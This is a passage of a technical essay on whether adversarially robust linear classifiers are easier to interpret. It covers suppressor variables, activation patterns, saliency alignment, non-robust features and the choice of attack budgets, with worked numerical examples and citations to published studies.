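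They consider two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Standard training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies with the weights Σ⁻¹μ. In the robust version, the attacker first moves each example by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, in the way that makes it fit the estimated distribution worst. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the estimated means stay the same, while the covariance becomes

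½Σ + tI + √(tΣ + ¼Σ²)

Here I is the identity matrix, which treats all inputs as unrelated and equally variable, and t is a number that grows from zero with the attack budget. For independent inputs, the formula replaces each variance v with ½v + t + √(tv + ¼v²). A variance close to zero becomes about t, so no input can seem steady enough to earn an enormous weight. In the two-input example the formula gives:

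| t | Ratio of weights | Tilting angle | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 40 | 83° | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1 : 6.2 | 75° | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1 : 1.0 | 40° | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 : 0.25 | 8° | 0.99 |
| Class-mean difference | 1 : 0.1 | 0° | 1.00 |

The gradient of the score therefore points more nearly from one class mean to the other. Ilyas and colleagues state a worst-case theorem that robust training reduces the largest angle between the gradient and the class-mean difference over all possible positions of the means. Their formula for the covariance holds for budgets below some limit and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which approaches the original very quickly as the number of inputs grows.

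Most linear classifiers aren't trained by maximum likelihood, but a result about the best achievable robust accuracy supports the same conclusion. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that the best robust classifier for two such classes is the best standard classifier for the same classes with their means moved closer together, each by no more than the attack budget. In the two-input example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 moves the mean of class +1 from (1, 0.1) to about (0.965, 0.006), which almost eliminates the difference between the classes on the second input. The ratio of the weights changes from 1 : 40 to 1 : 2.7, and the tilting angle falls from 83° to 64°.

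If the boundary tilts because the model has overfit to noise, straightening it removes an error and makes the picture clearer and more accurate. In the two-input example, the tilt comes from a real pattern, so straightening the boundary hides from the reader that the second input is the better predictor.

### Comparing the weights with a single image

The tilting angle compares the weights with an average over many images. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compare a saliency map g with the one image x that it is meant to explain. Their alignment score is

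α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂

The score is the length of the image x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the map. For a given image, the score is highest when the map is a copy of the image or its negative.

For a linear classifier, g is the weight vector w. If the classifier has no constant term, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. Robustness measured by this distance therefore equals the alignment α(x).

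Because of this identity, a high alignment score isn't separate evidence that a robust linear classifier is easier to interpret. Anything that moves the boundary away from an image raises the alignment by the same amount, whether or not the weights look any clearer. If the classifier gets every training example right and the classes are the same size, the average alignment equals Tanay and Griffin's average distance.

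If the classifier has a constant term b, an image's distance to the decision boundary may no longer equal its alignment. The distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, while the alignment doesn't change, so the two can differ by up to |b| / ‖w‖₂. For example, with weights (3, 4) and the image (2, 1), the alignment is 2. The distance is also 2 when b = 0, but only 0.2 when b = −9. Etmann and colleagues restore the equality by adding b/‖w‖₂² times w to the image. When b = −9, this changes the image to (0.92, −0.44), which is very different from the original.

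Deep networks have many constants and a different saliency map for each image, so the relation is looser. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a larger network on ImageNet at seven settings, penalizing the gradient of the loss instead of using adversarial training. The more robust networks had higher median alignment on both datasets, though on MNIST the rise levelled off among the most robust networks. Within a single MNIST network, images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary, but no such relation was visible across images on ImageNet.

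Etmann and colleagues trace both results to how close the networks are to being linear. They divide the gap between the top two class scores into a linear part, which is the image times the gradient, and a remainder due to the constants. On MNIST, the linear part made up almost all of the gap until the networks reached a certain level of robustness, and then its share quickly fell below half. The alignment stopped rising at about the same level. On ImageNet, the linear part's share grew with robustness.

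The median alignment on ImageNet could also have risen because the products of image and gradient became more spread out, without the maps looking any more like the photographs. These products were negative about as often as positive, and the score ignores their sign.

Other measures also show limits to the resemblance in networks. Srinivas and colleagues used a computed measure of visual similarity to compare gradients with an image-generating model's estimate of the direction that would make an image more typical of its class. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, and accuracy fell steeply in the most robust networks. In a linear classifier with a ridge penalty, by contrast, the weights keep approaching the difference between the class means as the penalty grows.

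*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes all the inputs that a network assigns to a class and measures how much their main directions of variation overlap with those of natural images. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones.

### Objections to the alignment score

Etmann and colleagues point out that the alignment score depends on how the pixels are encoded. For an image with two pixels, (0.8, 0.6), and weights (2, −1), the alignment is 0.45. If the image is stored as a negative, its pixels become (0.2, 0.4). Reversing the signs of the weights and adding 1 to the constant keeps every decision and distance the same, but the alignment drops to zero. The tilting angle is a better measure here because taking negatives reverses both the weights and the class-mean difference, so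 the angle between them stays the same. It still changes if some pixels are rescaled more than others.

They also note a problem with images that are mostly zeros, such as MNIST digits. The background is 0, so a weight there adds nothing to x·w but increases ‖w‖₂, which lowers the score. This penalises a classifier for using the absence of ink. A 3 differs from an 8 mostly in the blank space on its left, so weights there are a sensible part of any explanation. These weights also appear in the class-mean difference, since 8s have ink there.

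Etmann and colleagues reply that, for most kinds of image, higher alignment in the regions that distinguish the classes should go with greater interpretability. Their reply doesn't address the regions that the classes share. The lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look much the same, so a map that reproduces the whole 3 scores well on alignment without showing why the digit isn't a 5.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, propose comparing the gradient with the smallest change that would turn the image into a real member of the other class. For complex images they train a second network to estimate that change. The table gives this score and the image alignment, both on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, for deep networks with standard and adversarial training:

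| Task | Towards the other class: standard | Adversarial | With the image itself: standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large or small square | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.022 | 0.151 |
| MNIST 3 or 5 | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Chest X-ray, lung disease or not | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

Adversarial training raised both scores in all three tasks, and the gradients always matched the change towards the other class better than the image. This suggests that a robust map shows a contrast between classes, as the class-mean difference does for a linear classifier. The match is still weak, since a score of 0.345 corresponds to an angle of about 70°.

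Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also trained networks directly to raise their alignment score. On 3s and 5s, these networks scored 0.678, almost twice as high as the adversarially trained ones, but smaller ℓ∞ changes than those networks required were enough to make them misclassify half the images. So a network with better alignment isn't always more robust.

A saliency map can also resemble a photograph without explaining much about the network's decision. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that the strength of the map correlated with the edges in the image at about +0.56 for robust networks and about −0.45 for a standard one. Training a network to match its gradients to the edges gave it 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training, so the edges are related to how robust networks decide. But an outline of a dog looks like a dog whichever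 parts the network relied on, so someone shown the map may recognise the animal without learning what distinguished it from a wolf.

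## Can a weight be taken at face value?

An input can have a large weight even if it doesn't help predict the class on its own. For example, two inputs might have averages of (1, 0) in class +1 and (−1, 0) in class −1, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them within each class. The second input has the same distribution in both classes, so anyone who saw only that input would have to guess the class. Yet the most accurate classifier gives it a weight of about −4.7, compared with about 5.3 for the first input.

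The second input is useful because it measures most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second input from the first leaves the class averages at 1 and −1 but cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19. A classifier that uses this difference gets about 98.9% of examples right, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first input. Statisticians call an input like the second a suppressor variable.

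*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified model, diabetes raises the glucose reading by 40 and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. A classifier has to correct for the meal's effect on the reading, so the best weights are 0.4 for glucose and −0.16 for carbohydrates. Someone who took the negative weight at face value would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

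Suppressors can also occur in images. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model may put weight on a watermark to subtract it from the pixels it covers. The watermark then looks important in an explanation, even though the model isn't using it as a clue to the class.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a weight vector as a filter that has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise. You can't tell from a single weight which of these it is doing. In one of their examples, an input with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. They were writing for brain researchers, who often read large weights as a map of the regions involved in a task, a mistake that could lead a surgeon relying on the map to cut in the wrong place.

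A reader who wants to know where the signal appears needs what Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. For a classifier with a single score, it is

a = Σₓw / (variance of the score)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs over both classes together. Each entry of the pattern is how much an input rises, on average, when the score rises by 1. Haufe and colleagues prove that only this pattern leaves the unexplained part of the inputs uncorrelated with the score.

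In the two-input example, the first input has a variance of 2 over both classes, because the gap between the class averages adds to the noise. The second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives:

- First input: 2 × 5.26 − 0.9 × 4.74 = 6.26
- Second input: 0.9 × 5.26 − 1 × 4.74 = 0

The variance of the score is about 33, so the pattern is (0.19, 0). It points in the same direction as the class-mean difference, and its entry for the second input is zero.

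For classifiers fitted by least squares or by linear discriminant analysis (the method that gives the weights in this example), the pattern is always proportional to the covariance of each input with the label. With two classes, this gives the direction of the difference between the class means, which the weights also approach under strong ℓ2 adversarial training. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the pattern adds nothing to a comparison of the classes one input at a time. The match is not exact for logistic regression or for classifiers trained with a penalty.

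They tested the method on simulated data with 64 inputs arranged in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distracting signal appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared the results with the true pattern of the signal:

| Logistic regression | Correlation of the weights with the true pattern |
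|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 0.65 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.76 |

After the transformation, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three classifiers. Before it, all three had large weights in the upper-right corner, which contained no signal. These weights were consistent enough across datasets to pass a significance test, so even a stable weight is not reliable evidence of signal.

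Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation doesn't make weights interpretable. Their own figures seem to support a milder conclusion, since the ℓ2 penalty brought the weights considerably closer to the true pattern. But they chose the penalty's strength for accuracy, and at that strength the false corner remained. They also warn that sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern. A classifier may need only a few inputs to detect a signal that is present in many. It may also need many inputs to isolate a signal that is present in only one.

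Electrical recordings from the scalp provide a physical check, because a small source in the brain should produce a smooth, predictable pattern across the electrodes. Haufe and colleagues used a linear method to extract five rhythms from a recording with 59 electrodes. A single source could explain each rhythm's pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

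### How far robust training moves the weights

Adversarial training also moves the weights towards the class-mean difference, but it does so by changing the classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two normally distributed classes like these, no classifier of any kind is more robust than the best linear one, and that the best weights depend on the attack budget. For ℓ2 attacks, the version of their theorem in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* implies that the best weights are proportional to

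(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

where μ is the mean of class +1, Σ is the covariance within each class and λ grows with the budget. These are the weights that would be best without an attack if every input had extra, independent noise of variance λ. Extra noise weakens the correlation between the inputs, so there is less to gain by subtracting one from the other.

The table applies this to the two-input example. The last three columns show accuracy under attack for the best robust weights at each budget, for the standard weights, and for the weights (1, 0), which can be read at face value:

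| ℓ2 budget | Best robust weights, as a ratio | Their accuracy without attack | Best robust, attacked | Standard, attacked | (1, 0), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : −0.90 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 1 : −0.84 | 98.8% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 75.8% |
| 0.62 | 1 : −0.58 | 96.8% | 70.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 : −0.10 | 86.4% | 54.2% | 31.4% | 54.0% |

The weights (1, 0) outperform the standard ones once the budget reaches about 0.62. At that budget, the best robust classifier still has a substantial negative weight on the second input, which a reader could misinterpret. When the budget is large enough to bring that weight close to zero, the classifier does little better than guessing under attack. ℓ2 training makes the weights easier to interpret, but in this example most of the change happens at budgets where robustness is already poor.

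An ℓ∞ attack removes the suppressor sooner. In this example, the best weight on the second input is exactly zero at any ℓ∞ budget from about 0.47 up to 1, where no classifier can do better than guessing. At 0.47, the classifier gets 70% of attacked examples right and 84.1% of unaltered ones. The latter figure is almost 15 percentage points below the standard classifier's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues' transformation gives the same result from the standard classifier without reducing its accuracy.

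Applying the transformation to a robust classifier can produce the opposite error. For the weights (1, 0), multiplying by the covariance matrix gives (2, 0.9), so the pattern shows the second input at nearly half the strength of the first. This happens because the robust classifier's score contains all the noise of the first input, and the second input is correlated with that noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that if a model removes noise poorly, inputs that contain only noise show up in its pattern. In this example, people should read the weights of the robust classifier and the pattern of the standard one.

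### What the pattern leaves out

The pattern (0.19, 0) doesn't show how the standard classifier computes its score. If the second input rises by 1 and the first stays the same, the score falls by 4.7. Anyone who wants to predict the classifier's output, or to attack it, needs the weights.

Across the whole dataset, however, the score is uncorrelated with the second input, because when the second input is high, the first tends to be high too, and their effects on the score cancel. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this makes it unclear what it means for a model to "use" an input. They give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. We can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is exploiting a link between the attribute and job performance or removing the attribute's influence from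 other inputs.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extend patterns to non-linear models. They fit a linear approximation to the model near one example and relate the inputs to the approximation's output. They don't use the true label, because that would explain the task instead of the model. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, using the output or the label gives the same pattern up to scale, so the pattern in effect explains the task.

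Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several questions that people ask when they call an input relevant. Applied to the two-input example, the questions have different answers:

| Question about the second input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it associated with the class on its own? | No |
| Does it add information once the first input is known? | Yes |
| Does the standard classifier's score depend on it? | Yes |
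| Does the score with weights (1, 0) depend on it? | No |

A non-zero standard weight correctly answers the second question, because with normally distributed classes like these, an input's best weight is zero only when the input adds no information to the others. Reading the weight as an answer to the first question is a mistake. None of the four answers settles whether changing the input would change the outcome. For example, skipping breakfast would change the glucose reading but not whether the patient has diabetes.

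Common explanation methods don't prevent this mistake. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the results of many such methods for two inputs of this kind. Integrated gradients and several other popular methods assigned importance to the suppressor, while the pattern assigned it none. Testing an explanation by deleting an input doesn't help either. Setting the second weight to zero in the example lowers accuracy from 98.9% to 84.1%, which makes the input seem to carry information about the class.

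Another possible remedy is whitening, which replaces the inputs with uncorrelated combinations of them. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this approach. In the two-input example, symmetric whitening, which keeps each new input as close as possible to an old one, gives weights in the ratio 1 : −0.43. The new second input contains some of the old first input, so it differs between the classes. Its weight can be taken at face value, but only as the weight of this mixture.

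Martin and Haufe object to relying on measures that consider one input at a time, such as the pattern, because some inputs matter only in combination. If the label depends on whether two coin flips match, neither flip predicts it alone. A linear classifier couldn't learn that rule, so the objection is stronger for other models. Their alternative gives carbohydrates no importance in the diabetes example, but the analyst must know what causes what, which observations alone generally can't establish.

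It isn't clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the size of the effect is hard to estimate and likely varies between fields. The paper recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

### Short lists that change between samples

While a suppressor puts an uninformative input on the list, sparse training can leave an informative one off. Suppose two inputs are copies of each other and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same scores and have the same ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ1 penalty does not determine which is chosen. If the inputs are only nearly identical, chance variation in the sample can determine which one stays on the list. ℓ∞ adversarial training does not determine the choice between copies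 either, because the damage an attacker can do also depends on the ℓ1 norm.

*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version of this for lasso regression with three inputs. Two are equally good, slightly noisy measurements of one hidden quantity, and the third is independent of them. The lasso tends to start by selecting one of the two noisy measurements, with equal probability for each. The other then explains little of the remaining variation in the outcome, so the lasso selects the third input next.

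This also undermines the common safeguard of rerunning the lasso on many random subsets of the data and keeping the inputs it selects most often. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) explains that, with enough data, the lasso selects each of the two better inputs about half the time and the third almost always, even if the third matters less. Ranking the inputs by how often they were selected would then put the least important one first.

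The order in which the lasso selects inputs can vary even when the inputs are independent. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a noise-free simulation with three independent inputs of strength 1, 0.75 and 0.7. The lasso always selected the strongest first, but random sampling changed the order of the other two in 20% of cases because their strengths were so close.

The usual remedy for correlated inputs is the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty. If the two identical inputs have a total weight of 1, the sum of their squared weights is 1 when one input has all the weight and 0.5 when they share it equally. The elastic net therefore shares the weight, and both inputs stay on the list. The list is longer but depends less on the sample. It can still contain suppressors, because neither penalty distinguishes an input that cancels noise from one that carries the signal.

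Keeping every correlated input isn't always best for a reader. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) recommends keeping one representative when the inputs are interchangeable, and all of them when the correlation is spurious and each adds distinct information. For example, one of two thermometers in the same room is enough. But if two genes happen to be active together in one group of patients and affect the disease separately, dropping either would hide a real effect.

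## Are the features that survive robust training the ones people recognise?

A small attack on an image can reverse faint patterns but not bold ones. People also tend to overlook faint patterns, so we might expect a classifier trained to withstand the attack to rely on what people can see. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) likewise argues that deep networks trained against changes people ignore should learn to ignore those changes too. Whether this works depends on what "robust" means for a feature and how well the limit on the attacker's changes matches human perception.

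### Usefulness with and without an attack

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel, a weighted sum of all the pixels or a measure of how furry an animal looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiply its value by the label and average over the data. A feature is useful if the result is above zero, and robustly useful if the result stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every example. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the result below zero.

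For linear features this can be worked out exactly, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed. Let the feature be a·x divided by s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. The attacker can shift a·x by at most ε times the dual norm of a, just as with a classifier's score, so

usefulness under attack = correlation with the label − ε‖a‖*/s

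In the earlier example, two independent inputs average 1 and 0.1 in class +1 and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05 within each class. Without an attack, the second input is more useful, at 0.89 compared with 0.71 for the first. An attack of size 0.15 lowers the first input's usefulness to 0.60 and the second's to −0.45.

The standard deviation affects the size of the result but not its sign. With equally common classes, a single input is robustly useful exactly when half the difference between its class averages is more than ε. The same threshold determines which independent inputs keep their weights in ℓ∞ training.

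### Trucks, frogs and two constructions

Goh applied the formula to photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The features were the data's singular vectors, pixel patterns ranked by how much the photographs vary along them. Under an ℓ2 attack, the usefulness of a pattern of length 1 falls by ε/s, where s is how much the photographs vary along it, so the patterns with the least variation are the least robust. Goh found that high-frequency patterns, which are made of fine detail, were less robust and less useful. Goh's plot showed no patterns that were useful but not robust.

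Goh then built such features in two ways. The first adds up many weak, non-robust patterns, each with the sign that matches its correlation with the label, an idea Goh credits to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The second mixes a robust, useful pattern with a non-robust, useless one.

Here is an example of both constructions, using invented numbers. Suppose all the patterns are uncorrelated and have length 1. The smooth pattern has a standard deviation of 5, and each fine pattern has a standard deviation of 0.05. The attack can change each input by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 norm.

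| Feature | Usefulness | Loss under attack | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak fine pattern | 0.08 | 2.00 | −1.92 |
| Sum of a hundred such patterns | 0.80 | 2.00 | −1.20 |
| Smooth pattern | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Useless fine pattern | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Smooth and useless patterns mixed equally | 0.57 | 1.41 | −0.85 |

The sum of a hundred weak patterns is as useful a feature as the smooth pattern, but as fragile as each weak pattern alone. It is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, a real regularity in the data that people don't notice.

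The mixture also meets their definition, but only its smooth pattern carries information about the label, and the useless pattern causes nearly all its fragility. Goh considers this a flaw in the definition, which doesn't distinguish a fragile source of information from a robust source contaminated with noise.

The flaw can mislead someone looking at a picture of the weights. The fine pattern needs a weight 100 times larger than the smooth one to contribute equally to the mixture, so the picture would show the useless fine pattern and almost nothing of the smooth one. A reader might conclude that the classifier had found a signal too fine for people to see. The activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues would instead show the smooth pattern 100 times more strongly than the fine one.

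Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about the definition, but replied that their experiments rule out this explanation for the features their networks had learned. They had altered each training image slightly so that a standard network misclassified it, and then relabelled the image with the network's incorrect class. In one version, the original class determined the new one, so every dog might be relabelled as a cat. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

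The new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, when guessing would get 10%. It would have failed this test if the non-robust features had been mixtures of Goh's second kind, because the alterations would have changed only the useless part of each mixture. The robust part would still have indicated the original class, so the network would have learned, for example, to call dogs cats. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training.

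This is good evidence that deep networks use predictive patterns that people don't see. It doesn't show how much a linear classifier relies on them. Goh also notes that nobody has found a concise definition that separates the two constructions.

### Small changes and unnoticed ones

Ilyas and colleagues describe features as non-robust under "a human-selected notion of similarity". For images, this is usually a norm of the change in pixel values. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested these norms in a behavioural study and found that none of them fits human perception, nor do several more elaborate measures. It also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used such norms. Half of those did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with perception without giving evidence.

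If the perturbation budget is too small, the classifier still relies on some patterns that people can't see, and if it is too large, training also removes patterns that people depend on.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the second problem on MNIST. They altered 100 test digits to look like digits of another class, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4, and asked people to label the results. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit. An automatic method succeeded for 37% of the images, and manual editing for 88%.

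They then tested these images on a network proven to be 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automatic alterations and on 12% of the handmade ones, the latter being about as good as guessing. The network kept its answer, as it had been trained to do, even though the digit had turned into a different one. Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust networks differed from people more often on such images. They attribute this to "overly-robust" features, which predict the labels in the dataset and survive attacks but don't define the digit.

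A linear classifier can lose a recognisable feature even when the perturbation budget leaves that feature plainly visible. For example, every image in class +1 might have a black horizontal stroke in one of four rows, each equally likely, while those rows are blank in class −1. Anyone could tell the classes apart, and a linear classifier can do so by adding up the ink in the four rows, which gives 1 per column for class +1 and 0 for class −1.

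Now suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.25. In class +1, the attacker can lighten the stroke, which leaves 0.75 units of ink per column. In class −1, the attacker can add light grey to all four rows, which adds up to 1 unit per column. The blank images now score higher than the ones with a stroke, and no other weights on these pixels would do better on average. A person would still see a dark line in one image and a pale grey band in the other. Robust training would discard the stroke because a linear classifier can only add up ink, regardless of whether it forms a line.

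The features that survive robust training in a linear image classifier are bold and appear in the same place in every image. People recognise many of these, but they also recognise things whose position varies from image to image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on robustness in deep learning, points out that claims that robust vision models match human perception rest mostly on visualisations.

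### Tables and the choice of units

With tabular data, even the idea of an unnoticeable change is doubtful. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) imagine a fraud detector that sees a payment's amount and the device that sent it. They ask whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. The answer isn't obvious, and a fraudster may not care, since nobody is comparing the payment with an original.

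Word counts have a similar problem. Adding "not" or "the" to a film review changes one count by 1, so the two changes have the same size in every norm, but only "not" is likely to reverse the meaning. Android malware is a more extreme case, since its author can add whole features to an app without the user seeing them.

The units of the inputs also affect which features count as robust. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay. Those who repay have held their jobs for 4 years longer, on average, and owe $1,000 less. Half of each difference is 2 years and $500. With an attack budget of 1 on each input, the units decide which inputs are robustly useful:

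| Unit for time in job | Unit for debt | Half-differences | Robustly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Thousands of dollars | 2 and 0.5 | Time in job |
| Years | Hundreds of dollars | 2 and 5 | Both |
| Decades | Thousands of dollars | 0.2 and 0.5 | Neither |
| Decades | Hundreds of dollars | 0.2 and 5 | Debt |

The borrowers are the same in all four rows, and a loan officer would understand both inputs equally well in each. The attack differs, because a budget of 1 lets the attacker alter a job history by one year in the first two rows and by ten years in the other two. Ilyas and colleagues' rescaling of features doesn't change this, because the attacker's budget still applies to the original inputs.

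The obvious remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation before training, but different ways of rescaling the data can lead to different lists of features. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* compared two of them using the lasso, which behaves much like ℓ∞ adversarial training. One subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation, and the other divides by the largest absolute value. Of the five features with the largest weights under the first method, one had zero weight under the second on a housing dataset, all five did on a dataset of chemical compounds called triazines, and none did on another dataset.

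Images have the advantage that all pixels share a unit, but *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that transforming MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in ways that preserve their meaning still changed how robust adversarially trained models were.

Researchers have proposed several attack budgets for tabular data. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) measures each change relative to the input's standard deviation, so altering an input that normally varies little counts as a large change. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) weights each change by how likely an expert is to check that input. Training against an attacker with this second budget would tend to remove the inputs that experts ignore, because the attacker could change those the most. Experts would recognise the remaining inputs,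 but only because somebody had listed them in advance. According to *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for robustness on tabular data, nobody had compared the proposed measures with human judgement or with each other.

Kireev and colleagues propose limiting the attacker by the cost of changing the inputs instead of by a norm. For a linear classifier, suppose that changing input i costs cᵢ per unit and the attacker has a fixed budget. The attacker does the most damage by spending it all on the input with the largest |wᵢ|/cᵢ. Training against this attacker therefore permits large weights on inputs that are expensive to change. This is sensible for security, but it may not make the classifier any more meaningful to a reader. For example, a fraud detector might rely on the make of phone because phones cost money, and an investigator might reasonably not see how the phone relates to fraud.

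### Evidence from sound and genes

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, states that robust features match patterns people can perceive in images but not in other kinds of data. The two papers cited for this claim describe attacks on reading comprehension and speech recognition systems, and neither compares robust models with standard ones. The little direct evidence that exists comes from deep networks and is more favourable to robust training than Cresswell suggests.

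In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise words in sounds generated using speech networks. They started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a recording of speech. The new sound preserved the information in that stage's response but could differ from the recording in every other way. Listeners then tried to identify the word in the middle of the clip from a list of 793.

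Sounds matched at the late stages of standard networks sounded like noise to listeners. Sounds from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise in four of five comparisons when the training attacks altered the sound wave. They were easier still when the attacks altered the cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit. The improvement from the cochleagram fits the idea that robust features become more recognisable when the limit on the attacks is measured in terms closer to human perception.

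However, people were still far from perfect at recognising sounds from the late stages. Among the adversarially trained speech networks, Feather and colleagues saw no obvious relation between how robust a network was and how recognisable its sounds were. Adversarial training helped, but they couldn't explain the improvement by robustness alone.

In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) simulated gene activity in 2,700 cells of nine types, with 65 genes chosen in advance as the key ones. They trained a deep network to identify the cell types, applied six explanation methods, and counted how many key genes each found. For most cell types, the methods found more key genes after adversarial training.

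No people took part, so this is evidence about whether the network learned something true from the data, not about whether people would recognise it. Choosing the attack budget, ε, was also a problem because, as Sadria and colleagues note, images have well-established values but tables of this kind don't. They chose values between 1 and 1.2, which greatly reduced the standard network's accuracy but left the overall arrangement of the cells intact on a two-dimensional map. At 3.2 that arrangement broke down. The attacks were therefore small when judged by a map that a biologist might look at, which is different from judging them by whether a biologist would notice the changes in the numbers.

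### Starting from features with names

Robust training may produce recognisable features, but a designer can also start with such features and test whether the resulting model is robust. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tried this in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* with models that rate the emotions in film music.

In their interpretable model, a deep network converts the recording into seven ratings that musicians would understand, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. A linear layer then combines the ratings into eight emotion scores, such as tension and tenderness. They compared this model with an ordinary deep network, and with one that also passed everything through seven numbers but wasn't trained to make them match the musical ratings. They also trained versions of both comparison networks adversarially.

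| Model | Correlation with true ratings, no attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.73 |
| Ordinary network with seven unnamed numbers | 0.70 |
| Interpretable model | 0.67 |
| Adversarially trained versions of the ordinary networks | 0.67 and 0.66 |

An attack that changed each input value by at most 0.001 increased the errors of the two ordinary networks far more than those of the interpretable model, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained ones. The comparison with the unnamed numbers shows that reducing the music to seven numbers isn't enough to explain this. But the interpretable model was also trained on 5,000 music clips that musicians had rated for the seven qualities, while the ordinary networks were trained only on the 360 clips with emotion ratings. The extra data may have made it more robust, regardless of whether its features had names.

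The model is also only partly linear. A reader can inspect the 56 weights that link seven ratings to eight emotions and see, for instance, how much dissonance adds to tension. Those weights don't show why the deep network rated a piece as dissonant, and the attack alters the recording before the network rates it. The linear layer passes any change in the ratings on to the emotion scores, so the model is robust only if the network's ratings are stable. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one task.

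Naming the inputs does not protect a classifier that is linear in them from evasion. Every input to Drebin, the Android malware detector, has a name, but the standard version was still easy to evade.

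## How much accuracy does robustness cost a linear classifier?

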